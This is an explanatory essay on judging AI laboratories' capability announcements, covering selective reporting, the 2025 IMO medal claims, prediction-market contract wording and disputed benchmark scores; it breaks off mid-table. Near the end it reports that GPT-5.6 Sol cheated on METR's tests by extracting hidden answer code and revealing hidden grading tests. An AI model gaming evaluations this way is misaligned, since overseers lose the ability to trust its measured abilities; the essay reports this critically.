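A laboratory that publishes every result can still influence its readers by choosing a convenient test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor must report whatever her investigation finds, but she chooses how to investigate.

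The prosecutor chooses a method that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each implicated defendant is exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts. The prosecutor gets 60 convictions, although the judge knows that only 30 defendants are guilty and understands exactly how her method works.

A laboratory can do the same by choosing a test that a model with a real advance is certain to pass but that many ordinary models will pass too. Even if the laboratory commits to publishing the result, readers need to know how often ordinary models pass.

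### Why the right correction works on average

On average, selective reporting can't mislead a reader who starts with the right probability and knows how the laboratory decides what to announce. Suppose a laboratory runs ten of the tests described earlier in each of 10,000 cases and announces any pass. The advance is real in 2,000 of the cases, or 20%.

The laboratory announces an advance in about 1,998 of the 2,000 cases where the advance is real and in about 3,210 of the 8,000 where it is not. After an announcement, a reader who knows the laboratory's rule will therefore give the advance a probability of 1,998 out of 5,208, or 38%. Only about two of the 4,792 cases without an announcement contain a real advance, so the right probability in those cases is about 0.04%. Averaged over all 10,000 cases, the reader's probability is still 20%.

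The same reasoning works for any rule for choosing what to announce. The reader's probability after each possible message is the share of real advances among the cases that produce that message. A laboratory can change which cases produce which message, but not the total number of real advances. Yudkowsky calls this principle the conservation of expected evidence. So hype can bias the forecasts of someone with a sound prior only if that person misunderstands how the laboratory chooses what to announce.

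The bias can go in either direction. With a true rate of 20% in every case, the averages are:

| Tests the laboratory runs | Tests the reader assumes | Probability after an announcement | Probability after silence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 38% | 0.04% | 20% |
| 10 | 1 | 71% | 12% | 43% |
| 1 | 20 | 28% | almost 0% | 4% |

On average, the trusting reader in the middle row gives the advance more than twice the right probability. The suspicious reader in the bottom row makes an equally serious mistake. That reader gives the advance a probability of only 28% after an announcement that should raise it to 71%, and of zero after a silence that should leave it at 12%.

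Yudkowsky warns against using selective reporting as an excuse to dismiss any unwelcome evidence. People who dislike a conclusion have often already heard the best arguments against it. If so, they have no reason to assume that a speaker who supports the conclusion is hiding further facts against it, and they should take the uncomfortable facts seriously.

A forecaster who corrects perfectly for a laboratory's selective reporting will be right on average, but still less accurate than one who has seen all the results. Similarly, the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example has accurate beliefs about the probability of guilt, yet convicts 30 innocent people whom a better investigation would have cleared.

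The rule a speaker uses to choose what to report is also much harder to know in life than in an example. *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), by the AI alignment theorist Abram Demski, argues that even an idealised reasoner faces this difficulty. Suppose a listener believes that a speaker is honest but might say anything that doesn't contradict what is already known. To have consistent beliefs about what the speaker will say, the listener would have to recognise every hidden contradiction in advance, and no computer program can do this for all mathematical statements.

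Forecasters face a more ordinary version of the problem. They would have to estimate how many experiments the laboratory ran, which results its staff thought worth publishing, and whether anyone would have announced a different success had this one failed. Demski's objection is a good reason not to treat a corrected likelihood ratio as exact. But a forecaster who refuses to estimate the rule and takes an announcement at face value is in effect assuming the laboratory ran one test. It's better to try several plausible numbers of tests and see how much the answer changes.

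### Whether people make the correction

Experiments suggest that many people don't correct for selection even when they know the rule. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) asked participants at the University of Bonn to estimate the average of six numbers, which a computer drew at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Participants first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the same side of 100 as their guess, adding some from the other side only if needed to show at least three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before starting, and they earned more for accurate estimates.

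In one task, people who guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. They could infer that the two missing numbers were below 100, and such numbers average 70, so the best estimate of the overall average was 110. A control group saw the same four numbers plus a 70 in place of each missing one, and its average estimate was 109.8. The group that had to infer the missing numbers averaged 119.4, almost halfway from 110 to the 130 that someone who ignored them would give.

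Results were similar across all eight tasks. On a scale where 0 means estimating correctly and 1 means ignoring the missing numbers completely, the 74 people who saw only selected numbers scored about 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the 38 in the control group. The group average is misleading for participants who used a consistent method, because 87% of them either corrected fully or didn't correct at all.

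When Enke asked directly, almost 80% of participants correctly gave the average of numbers known to be above or below 100, so arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle. Many seem not to have thought about the missing numbers. A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers they couldn't see reduced the average error from 0.5 to 0.3 on the same scale, and the median from 0.5 to 0.1. Participants also ignored missing numbers more often when the visible ones were harder to add up. A forecaster working through a long technical report may be especially likely to forget what the laboratory left out, and a written reminder to ask about it could help.

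Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the unravelling argument with a game much like the example above. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it truthfully or stay silent. Another then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for a closer guess, and the first player earned more for a higher one. In theory, nearly everyone should have revealed their numbers, but players revealed high numbers and withheld low ones. Many guessers weren't suspicious enough of silence and guessed too high. The players who stayed silent predicted the guessers' behaviour accurately on average, so they had good reason to hide low numbers. A column at VoxEU, an economics website, concluded that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

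Whether practice helps is less clear. Jin and colleagues found that players who did not receive repeated feedback were not suspicious enough, which suggests that feedback may correct the mistake. In Enke's experiment, however, people who learned the right answers to six practice tasks did no better afterwards. AI forecasters get less feedback than either group, since they may wait years for a question to resolve and may never learn which results a laboratory withheld.

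Selection can also mislead people who learn from others' successes. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) describes an investment game in which participants could learn from the outcomes of other people's investments. Participants showed strong selection neglect, which did more harm when the other investors were more sophisticated. Skilled investors avoid bad projects, so the outcomes of the projects they choose make projects in general look better than they are. An AI laboratory whose staff are good at spotting promising experiments may similarly give outsiders too favorable a view of what its models can do.

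These experiments used simple games with small payments, and the participants were not professional forecasters or traders. Experienced forecasters may do better. But the participants knew the rules of the game, whereas forecasters have to guess how a laboratory chooses what to publish.

People also misjudge sources whose bias they know. Montanari and Nunnari (2019), in *Audi Alteram Partem*, asked 201 people in the United States to guess which of two possible states was true after consulting one of two biased sources. Each source always reported its favoured state when that state was true, and sometimes reported it when it wasn't. A report against the source's bias was therefore always correct. Participants put too much trust in reports that fitted a source's bias and too little in reports that went against it. Forecasters who make the same mistake will give too little weight to a laboratory's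 admission that its new model did badly on a test. Unlike in the experiment, though, such an admission isn't conclusive, because a company might concede a small weakness to make its other claims more believable.

Montanari and Nunnari's model also helps to explain whom a doubtful forecaster should ask for a second opinion. Suppose the forecaster thinks an advance is 20% likely to be real and can consult either an enthusiast or a critic. The enthusiast endorses every real advance and half of the false ones. The critic rejects every false advance and half of the real ones. If the enthusiast endorses the claim, its probability rises only to a third, but if the critic endorses it, the claim is certainly true. The forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.16 without a second opinion, 0.13 after consulting the enthusiast, and 0.09 after consulting the critic.

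## Matching the claim to the question being forecast

A true announcement can have little bearing on the question a forecaster is trying to answer. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each claimed a gold-medal score for an AI system at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. Both claims held up, yet people who had bet on Polymarket that an AI would win gold that year appear to have lost their money. Before calculating a likelihood ratio, a forecaster should check:

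- which system produced the result, and whether outsiders can use it
- what the task was
- what tools, time and number of attempts the system had
- who graded the work
- what earlier systems could already do
- what the forecasting question names as its resolution source, the body or page that decides the outcome

### Two identical scores

IMO contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each, and they must prove their answers. In 2025, 67 of the 630 contestants won gold, according to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI chatbots claim gold at International Math Olympiad*. Both companies' systems solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, so each scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold.

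OpenAI announced its score on 19 July. Its researcher Alexander Wei wrote that an experimental model had worked under the contestants' rules, in a post that Simon Willison quotes in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025). *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) reports Wei as saying that three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently.

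Google DeepMind announced its score two days later. Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the IMO's coordinators had graded the system's proofs by the same criteria they use for students' work.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| System | Experimental model | Advanced version of Gemini Deep Think |
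| Release plans | Nothing this good at mathematics for several months | Selected testers first, then paying subscribers |
| Tools and time | No tools or internet; contest time limits | The same |
| Preparation | General methods, according to OpenAI | Extra training on reasoning and proofs, a collection of good solutions, and hints about IMO problems |
| Graders | Three former medallists | IMO coordinators |
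| Score | 35 of 42 | 35 of 42 |

Official grading is better evidence than marks from graders a company has found itself. Evan Chen (2025), who was an IMO coordinator, explains in *IMO 2024 and 2025* that coordinators work from a marking scheme fixed for each problem before the exam. The schemes aren't public. A few weeks before the contest, Myers argued in an online discussion with Buzzard (Myers and Buzzard 2025) that a company wanting marks comparable with the students' would need IMO coordinators to do the marking. The difference mattered less than usual in this case because both companies published their proofs, so any mathematician could look for mistakes.

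The IMO coordinators graded only the proofs, so outsiders had to rely on both companies' own accounts of everything else. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that the organisation could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing they used and whether any person had helped, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*. Google's announcement ends with a similar caution.

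The number of attempts is especially easy to overlook. Scientific American points out that AI models often write several solutions and submit the one they rate highest, as if a group of students had worked separately and handed in only the best answer. If the system chooses the solution, the extra attempts are part of how it works, though they may make it expensive to run, but if an employee chooses it, the score partly measures the employee's skill.

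Hints could matter even more. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* says that including even the number 6 in the prompt for the fourth problem would amount to cheating. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in the newsletter The Sizzle, warned against simple comparisons between AI models, or between models and students, when the competing teams chose their own test methods.

### The dispute over timing

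Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, said his company had held back its announcement because the IMO's board originally asked all AI laboratories to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. OpenAI's Noam Brown replied that a board member had asked OpenAI only to wait until after the award ceremony, and that it had done so. Willison (2025) quotes both men.

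Both accounts may be accurate. The IMO asked the companies it was working with to publish on 28 July, according to The Express Tribune, and OpenAI wasn't one of them. Brown said the organisers had invited OpenAI to a Lean version of the contest, which it declined, but had never offered it one in ordinary language.

From Saturday to Monday, Google had a result as good as OpenAI's and said nothing about it. A forecaster who took that silence to mean OpenAI had pulled ahead would have been wrong. Willison at first repeated a rumour that Google's team was waiting for its public-relations department, then corrected it. None of this affects whether the proofs were correct.

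### How much the medal added

Before the contest, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, warned in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* that some results might generate hype without being very informative. It pointed out that AI systems were already good at such problems. Its August follow-up, *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), argued that the medals were such a result, mostly because of bad luck in the choice of problems.

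The analysis uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team:

| Problem | Subject | Difficulty rating | Both AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved it |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved it |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved it |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved it |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved it |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Failed |

An IMO usually has two easy problems, two medium and two hard. The 2025 IMO had only one hard problem. Chen rated it 50, a rating that only two other IMO problems have received since 2000, and only six of the 630 students solved it completely.

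AI systems had already solved harder problems than the five in this set. Google's AlphaProof solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. In May 2025, Google announced that Deep Think had solved one rated 30 from that year's US national olympiad. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, already publicly available, solved the problem rated 25 in one test and earned substantial partial credit on the two rated 15.

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether the new systems could solve problems rated 40 or would fail on problems rated above 30. Either kind of system would probably have solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. The likelihood ratio between the two possibilities is therefore close to 1, so the medal is almost no help in deciding which is right.

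Epoch AI also read the proofs and found no sign of a new kind of reasoning. The third problem can be solved by substituting prime numbers into the condition it states, which is an obvious thing to try. The first has a short geometric solution that a person can see from a diagram, but the AI systems reached the same conclusion through paragraphs of algebra. The sixth required much more creativity, and no AI system found even the right answer.

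The medal was better evidence of reliability. Each company's model had one submission per problem, and Epoch judged all five proofs to be free of logical gaps. If a system could prove each of these problems 60% of the time, and its successes were independent, it would get all five right only 8% of the time. At 95% per problem, it would do so 77% of the time. The result is therefore about 10 times as likely from the more reliable system.

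### The case for a larger update

Epoch's comparison with AlphaProof leaves out the help and extra time that system had. In 2024, experts had to translate the problems into a formal language, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them. A year later, both companies' models read the problems as the students did and finished within the time limit. Willison thought this made the 2025 result much more impressive, but the score alone doesn't reflect the difference.

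Publicly available systems were also far behind. *MathArena* (2025), which tests AI models on newly published contest problems, reports that the models it evaluated scored below 40% on the same exam, while the two medal-winning systems scored 83%. A forecaster asking when AI will be dependable enough for long technical work should care about that gap, even if solving the problems produced no new mathematics.

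OpenAI made a broader case in Wei's post, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. Wei described a progression from test questions that take the best people about six seconds to IMO problems that take them about 100 minutes. He also stressed that proofs are hard to check automatically and that the company had not relied on narrow methods built for the task. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* calls the claim about methods the most impressive part of the announcement. If it is true, the same methods should work outside mathematics contests. But only OpenAI could confirm it, so it deserves less confidence than the score.

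In September, Breuer (2025) reported on Google's blog that a version of Deep Think had reached gold-medal level in another field, programming, at the world finals of a university contest. The model solved one problem that no student team solved, which is the kind of evidence Epoch had found missing in July.

In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang claimed a gold-level score from widely available models by using careful prompts and repeated checking. If so, the ability was already there, as Epoch argued, and the medals were less of a leap. But it would also mean that forecasters who relied on the models' ordinary scores had been underestimating them.

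Mathematicians were divided between admiration and caution. In another post, Willison (2025) quotes Daniel Litt, who called the result "immensely impressive" but said it was obviously not clear that an AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was on the horizon. Litt pointed out that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He allowed that some or all of the remaining obstacles might be overcome soon.

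Epoch's analysis estimated how much the medals added to earlier evidence, and did not predict slow progress. A forecaster who had followed AlphaProof and Deep Think should have expected rapid progress before July 2025, so the medals gave only a modest reason to expect more. Someone who had ignored those systems needed to raise their forecast much further.

### One result, several contracts

Before the contest, people could bet in several places on what sounded like the same event. In Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, any AI system qualified if it reached a gold-medal score within the human time limits and without the internet, and if reliable publications reported the result within a month. The July announcements appeared to meet those terms.

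Kalshi asked a narrower question in its market *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?*, where a Yes contract cost about 30 cents in spring 2025. Under the market's rules, Kalshi would verify the outcome with the IMO Grand Challenge Committee and the trading firm XTX Markets. Polymarket's 2025 contract similarly relied on two outside projects, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO). The AIMO is a $10 million prize competition run on the data-science site Kaggle, according to NII's *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026).

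One Manifold user noticed that the real-money markets stood at about 30% while Manifold was at 70%. Another suggested that the real-money contracts were probably about an open-source AI winning gold. The gap may also have reflected different traders or Manifold's use of play money. But if the wording explained all of it, and the real-money contracts could pay only if an AI reached a gold-medal score, then the chance that they would pay given such a score was 30 divided by 70, or about 43%. News that made the score certain should have raised their price to about 43 cents. A trader who bought at 90 cents on hearing of the medals would have been betting on a decision by the named organisations, about which the news gave very little information.

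Polymarket's wording made this mistake easy. Under its first sentence, the contract would pay if "any AI gets a gold medal" at the IMO, and only the later sentences named the outside projects. Read literally, even the first condition is one an AI could doubtfully meet, since the IMO gives its medals to students. Traders exchanged about $1.0 million on the contract, according to Accrue's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2025?*. Struct, a site that republishes Polymarket's trading data, lists 929 traders and last trades at 0.1 cents for Yes and 99.9 cents for No. Prices that extreme, months after two gold-level scores, strongly suggest that Polymarket settled the contract at No.

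A third kind of question depended on who could use the system. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) required that people outside the laboratory be able to get a gold-level result with a system that had been accessible before the contest. It resolved No on 29 July. The medal-winning models weren't eligible, and the question's creator cited MathArena's tests of the eligible models.

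One user objected that Huang and Yang had apparently achieved gold with an accessible model, and asked for more time to try other prompts. The creator replied that Huang and Yang had given the model hints and sampled one solution 20 times. He argued that anyone who already knows the answers can steer a model towards them, perhaps without meaning to. He promised to pay Yes bettors twice their lost winnings if the same prompts also got those older models to gold, or close to it, at the 2026 IMO. That is a good test of whether the models can solve the problems or the prompts give them the answers, because nobody could have fitted the prompts to problems that didn't yet exist.

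| Question | What had to happen | Effect of the July 2025 medals |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, any AI | Reliable reports of a gold-level score under contest conditions | Terms apparently met |
| Manifold, accessible AI | Outsiders get a gold-level score from a system accessible before the contest | Resolved No |
| Polymarket, 2025 | The IMO Grand Challenge or AIMO shows that an AI has won | Apparently settled at No |

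### Perfect scores and a falling price

In November 2025, Polymarket opened a new contract, *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?*, with the same two sources and almost the same wording as the previous year's. In April 2026, Orrery's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* showed Yes at 78 cents and rated the risk of a disputed resolution as medium. Trades recorded by Struct show that people were paying 82 cents for Yes by 12 June, even though the earlier contract had apparently settled at No after two gold-level scores.

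In July 2026, Huawei and RedNote, a Chinese social-media company also known as Xiaohongshu, each claimed that its AI system had scored a perfect 42, more than a gold medal requires. The companies received the problems after the students had sat the exam, and RedNote said that its system's answers went to the IMO's organisers for grading, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Only seven of the 666 students scored 42. Richard Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that RedNote's model was still in beta testing and that the company promised to release it openly "in the near future".

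The same checks apply to the claims that two Chinese AI models solved the Mathematical Olympiad problems without error. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026), RedNote said the rules prohibited people from giving hints, editing answers or choosing among several solutions. That would rule out the worst kind of selection, but neither company published enough detail for outsiders to compare their computing power or number of attempts. The newspaper also stressed that the systems had not competed in the official contest. The Standard reports that Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, said he had run his own test of the problems on four other AI systems and that all of them scored 42. His test is weaker evidence than official grades, but it suggests that the two Chinese results weren't flukes.

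For a question about whether AI could reach gold-medal standard, these results left almost no doubt. The price of Polymarket's contract nevertheless collapsed:

| Date in 2026 | Price or displayed chance of Yes | Total traded |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May | 61% to 75% | $4,776 |
| 12 June | 82 cents | About $6,000 |
| 23 August | 15% to 22% | $10,014 |

The May and August figures come from saved copies of Polymarket's page, which gave different percentages in different places. The most likely explanation for the fall is that traders realised high scores might not count. Before July, they could hope that a spectacular result would persuade one of the named projects to declare a winner. By late August, AI systems had achieved the best possible score, but the contract was still open.

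A price of 15% was not necessarily too high, because the contract runs until 31 December 2026 and an open release of RedNote's model might make it easier for one of the projects to recognise a winner. But most of the trades Struct recorded in early June were worth less than $20, so even the 82-cent price may have reflected the views of only a few people. Anyone who read that price as an 82% chance that AI would reach gold standard misunderstood the contract, and reading the August price as a sign of fading AI progress was a worse mistake.

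### Leaderboards and company statements

Some contracts pay according to which company has the "best" AI model on a certain date. In June 2026, according to Struct, traders had put about $1.85 million into whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of the month, and Yes stood at 89%. A leaderboard typically decides such questions, often one that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Traders therefore have to forecast a leaderboard position, which depends on what voters like and on details such as when the final ranking is read and how ties are handled.

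An announcement affects a leaderboard contract only if the model can enter the leaderboard before the deadline. When OpenAI claimed its medal, it had no plans to release a model that good at mathematics for several months, so the claim was little help in predicting who would lead a leaderboard at the end of August 2025. If a new model has a 25% chance of appearing before the deadline and a 60% chance of taking first place if it does, it has only a 15% chance of deciding the contract.

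Other contracts depend on what a company states. One might pay if a laboratory announces by the end of the year that it has built human-level AI, even if the claim is false. The laboratory's reasons to exaggerate make Yes more likely on this contract, whereas they make the announcement weaker evidence on a question about the technology itself. Employees may know what the company plans to announce, and a few of them can decide it, so other traders should be wary of a sudden rise in the price. Traders should also check whose statements count and whether a later retraction would change the result. An executive's post, like the one about the ten Erdős problems, might not qualify as a statement by the company.

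Suppose a forecaster gives the laboratory a 10% chance of building human-level AI by the deadline, and expects it to announce success 80% of the time if it has succeeded and 15% of the time if it has not. The chance of an announcement is then 8% plus 13.5%, or 21.5%, so a contract that pays on the announcement is worth more than twice as much as one that pays only on the achievement. If the announcement comes, the contract on it pays in full, but the probability that the laboratory has built human-level AI rises only from 10% to about 37%.

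## How announced benchmark scores have held up

Forecasters who want to know how often laboratories' announcements are false alarms could start with benchmark scores, because outsiders can often run the same test on the same model. In the best comparison available, developers' scores were close to outsiders' scores. Some famous scores differed more, usually because the laboratory and the outsiders had tested different versions of a model or given it different amounts of help.

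### Routine scores

Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, with its own test results. The comparison covered the best model Epoch AI had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
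| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

Epoch compared eight benchmark scores with its own results and found no statistically significant differences. It concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch used one from an outside evaluator that the company endorsed. Of the other seven scores, six were higher than Epoch's, and the average difference was 1.1 points. That difference could easily be due to chance, and few forecasts would depend on a single point.

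The comparison can't rule out modest exaggeration, because a score had to differ from Epoch's by roughly four to six points to count as significant. It also covers only one test, in which models answer multiple-choice questions one at a time and so gain little from a harness with better tools or memory management. On longer tasks, the choice of harness can affect scores more than the choice of model.

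### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

Epoch created FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25.2% of them, up from a previous best of 2.0%, according to a company chart published by The Decoder, an AI news site. On 18 April 2025, after OpenAI released o3 to the public, Epoch reported that the released model scored about 10%.

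OpenAI had given some warning of this. Its December results also included a lower figure that matched the one Epoch later found, according to an article carried by BusinessGhana. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, had said on a livestream that the company got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model did much more computing on each problem.

Epoch suggested that the gap might exist because OpenAI used a more powerful harness, used more computing power, or tested o3 on a different version of the benchmark, with 180 problems rather than Epoch's 290.

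The change in problems probably can't explain the whole gap. If the newer version kept all 180 older problems, a model that solved 25% of them would have solved 45. That would be 15.5% of the newer version's 290 problems, even if the model failed every problem Epoch added. Some of the remaining drop could be luck, but extra computing or a better harness probably accounts for much of it.

The 10% was the better guide to what customers could get from o3, while the 25% was evidence of what OpenAI could achieve by spending more, though only OpenAI had measured it. The 25% was also an early sign of progress that soon became hard to dispute. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reported four days after Epoch's test that newer OpenAI models had already overtaken o3 on the benchmark. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, a harder set of problems that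 Epoch had added to FrontierMath. Taking the disappointing result of April 2025 as a sign that AI was making little progress in mathematics would have been a much larger mistake than believing the 25%.

#### Who paid for the test

A few weeks after OpenAI's announcement, people learned that the company had funded the benchmark. In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong contributor complained that contractors working on FrontierMath had not known about the funding. The contributor believed most of them had expected Epoch to keep the questions and answers private and to be the only organisation running the test. Meyer (2025) covered the dispute for Fortune in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*.

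Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reports that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 that Epoch was still preparing as a holdout set. Under its contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly as the sponsor. Epoch asked before it launched the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before announcing o3. The contract did allow Epoch to tell the problem-writers that an AI company was paying, and Epoch accepted that it should have been more open with them.

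The funding mattered because a model trained on the solutions could score well without being able to solve similar problems. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, but only verbally. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI's score was accurate but that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the holdout set.

The April result is weak evidence that OpenAI kept its promise. A model that had memorised the solutions should have done well on Epoch's test too, unless OpenAI had trained the December version differently. OpenAI's funding also didn't stop Epoch from publishing a score less than half as high as OpenAI's own.

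### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. One of them, Maverick, did well on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote for one of two anonymous answers. But Meta had entered a different version from the one it released. The leaderboard's operator, LMArena, complained in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

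When LMArena then tested the released version, it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of them much older, according to Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. A social-media user posted on 11 April that it ranked 32nd. Outsiders needed four months to test o3, but they caught this substitution within days because anyone could download the released model.

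The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He was leaving Meta on bad terms, but his account fits LMArena's. Still, Maverick's published GPQA score was within three points of Epoch's. One misleading score in a launch is a reason to check the others more closely, but it doesn't prove that they are all false.

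#### Private versions

Meta had also privately tested 27 variants of its models before the launch, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which drew on data from about two million of the Arena's contests. The Arena let some companies test variants this way and publish only the best score, which luck tends to inflate.

Singh and colleagues tried this themselves by entering two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069. On the Arena's scale, a model with a 17-point lead should win only about 52% of its contests against the other, but four other models ranked between the two copies. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

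The paper's simulations suggest that testing many variants gains more, but its estimates of how much are inconsistent. The paper gives about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 for twenty in another.

Companies can also learn what the Arena's users like. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's additional training from 0% to 70%. The model's win rate on a test that closely tracks the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. Most of the team worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, as they acknowledge in the paper. That gave them a reason to look for unfairness, but the experiment with identical copies is simple enough for a rival to repeat.

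Traders betting on who would lead the Arena had to consider rule changes as well as voters' tastes. LMArena updated its policies after the Maverick dispute, so a model could lose a high rank before the contract closed.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games that come without instructions. A model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 on games it keeps off its public list. Its write-up, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

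The same model, Astra, played in both harnesses. In the Standard harness, it could carry forward only the notes it wrote. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and it condensed its record of the game when that grew too long. The table gives its score at each level of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

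| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The better scores also cost less, with the 99.9% costing about $19,000 and the 62.7% costing $26,000.

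OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8% on the leaderboard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The company estimated that the average human tester would score 48%.

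OpenAI had an obvious interest in finding fault with a test on which its model did badly, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra, two months later, confirmed that these settings make an enormous difference. Independent scores can be less biased than a lab's own but still too low, so a forecaster who always prefers them may underestimate what a model can do.

ARC Prize still defends the Standard harness. It argues that a truly general intelligence should manage with a minimal interface, and that companies' models are easier to compare if they all use the same one. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings its customers use. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. A forecaster should use the Standard score to compare laboratories, and the score with customer settings to judge what Astra can do in practice.

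Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a gain of 92 points, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch coverage made this mistake. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, a gain of 55 points. The other 37 points came from changing the harness.

Still, 55 points was a huge advance. In July, a sceptic could have dismissed Sol's 38.3% because OpenAI had run the test its own way on public games. By September, Astra had passed that level on ARC Prize's preferred harness and on games that weren't public.

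The 99.9% on OpenAI's launch page was also an outside measurement, made by ARC Prize, so forecasters did not need to wait for a check, but they did need to know what the test covered. ARC Prize called Astra's performance a step change and found that, with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels. But it declined to call the model a human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which much real work lacks.

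### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol in June but found that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, its submissions included code to reveal the hidden tests that METR would use to mark them.

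The result depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
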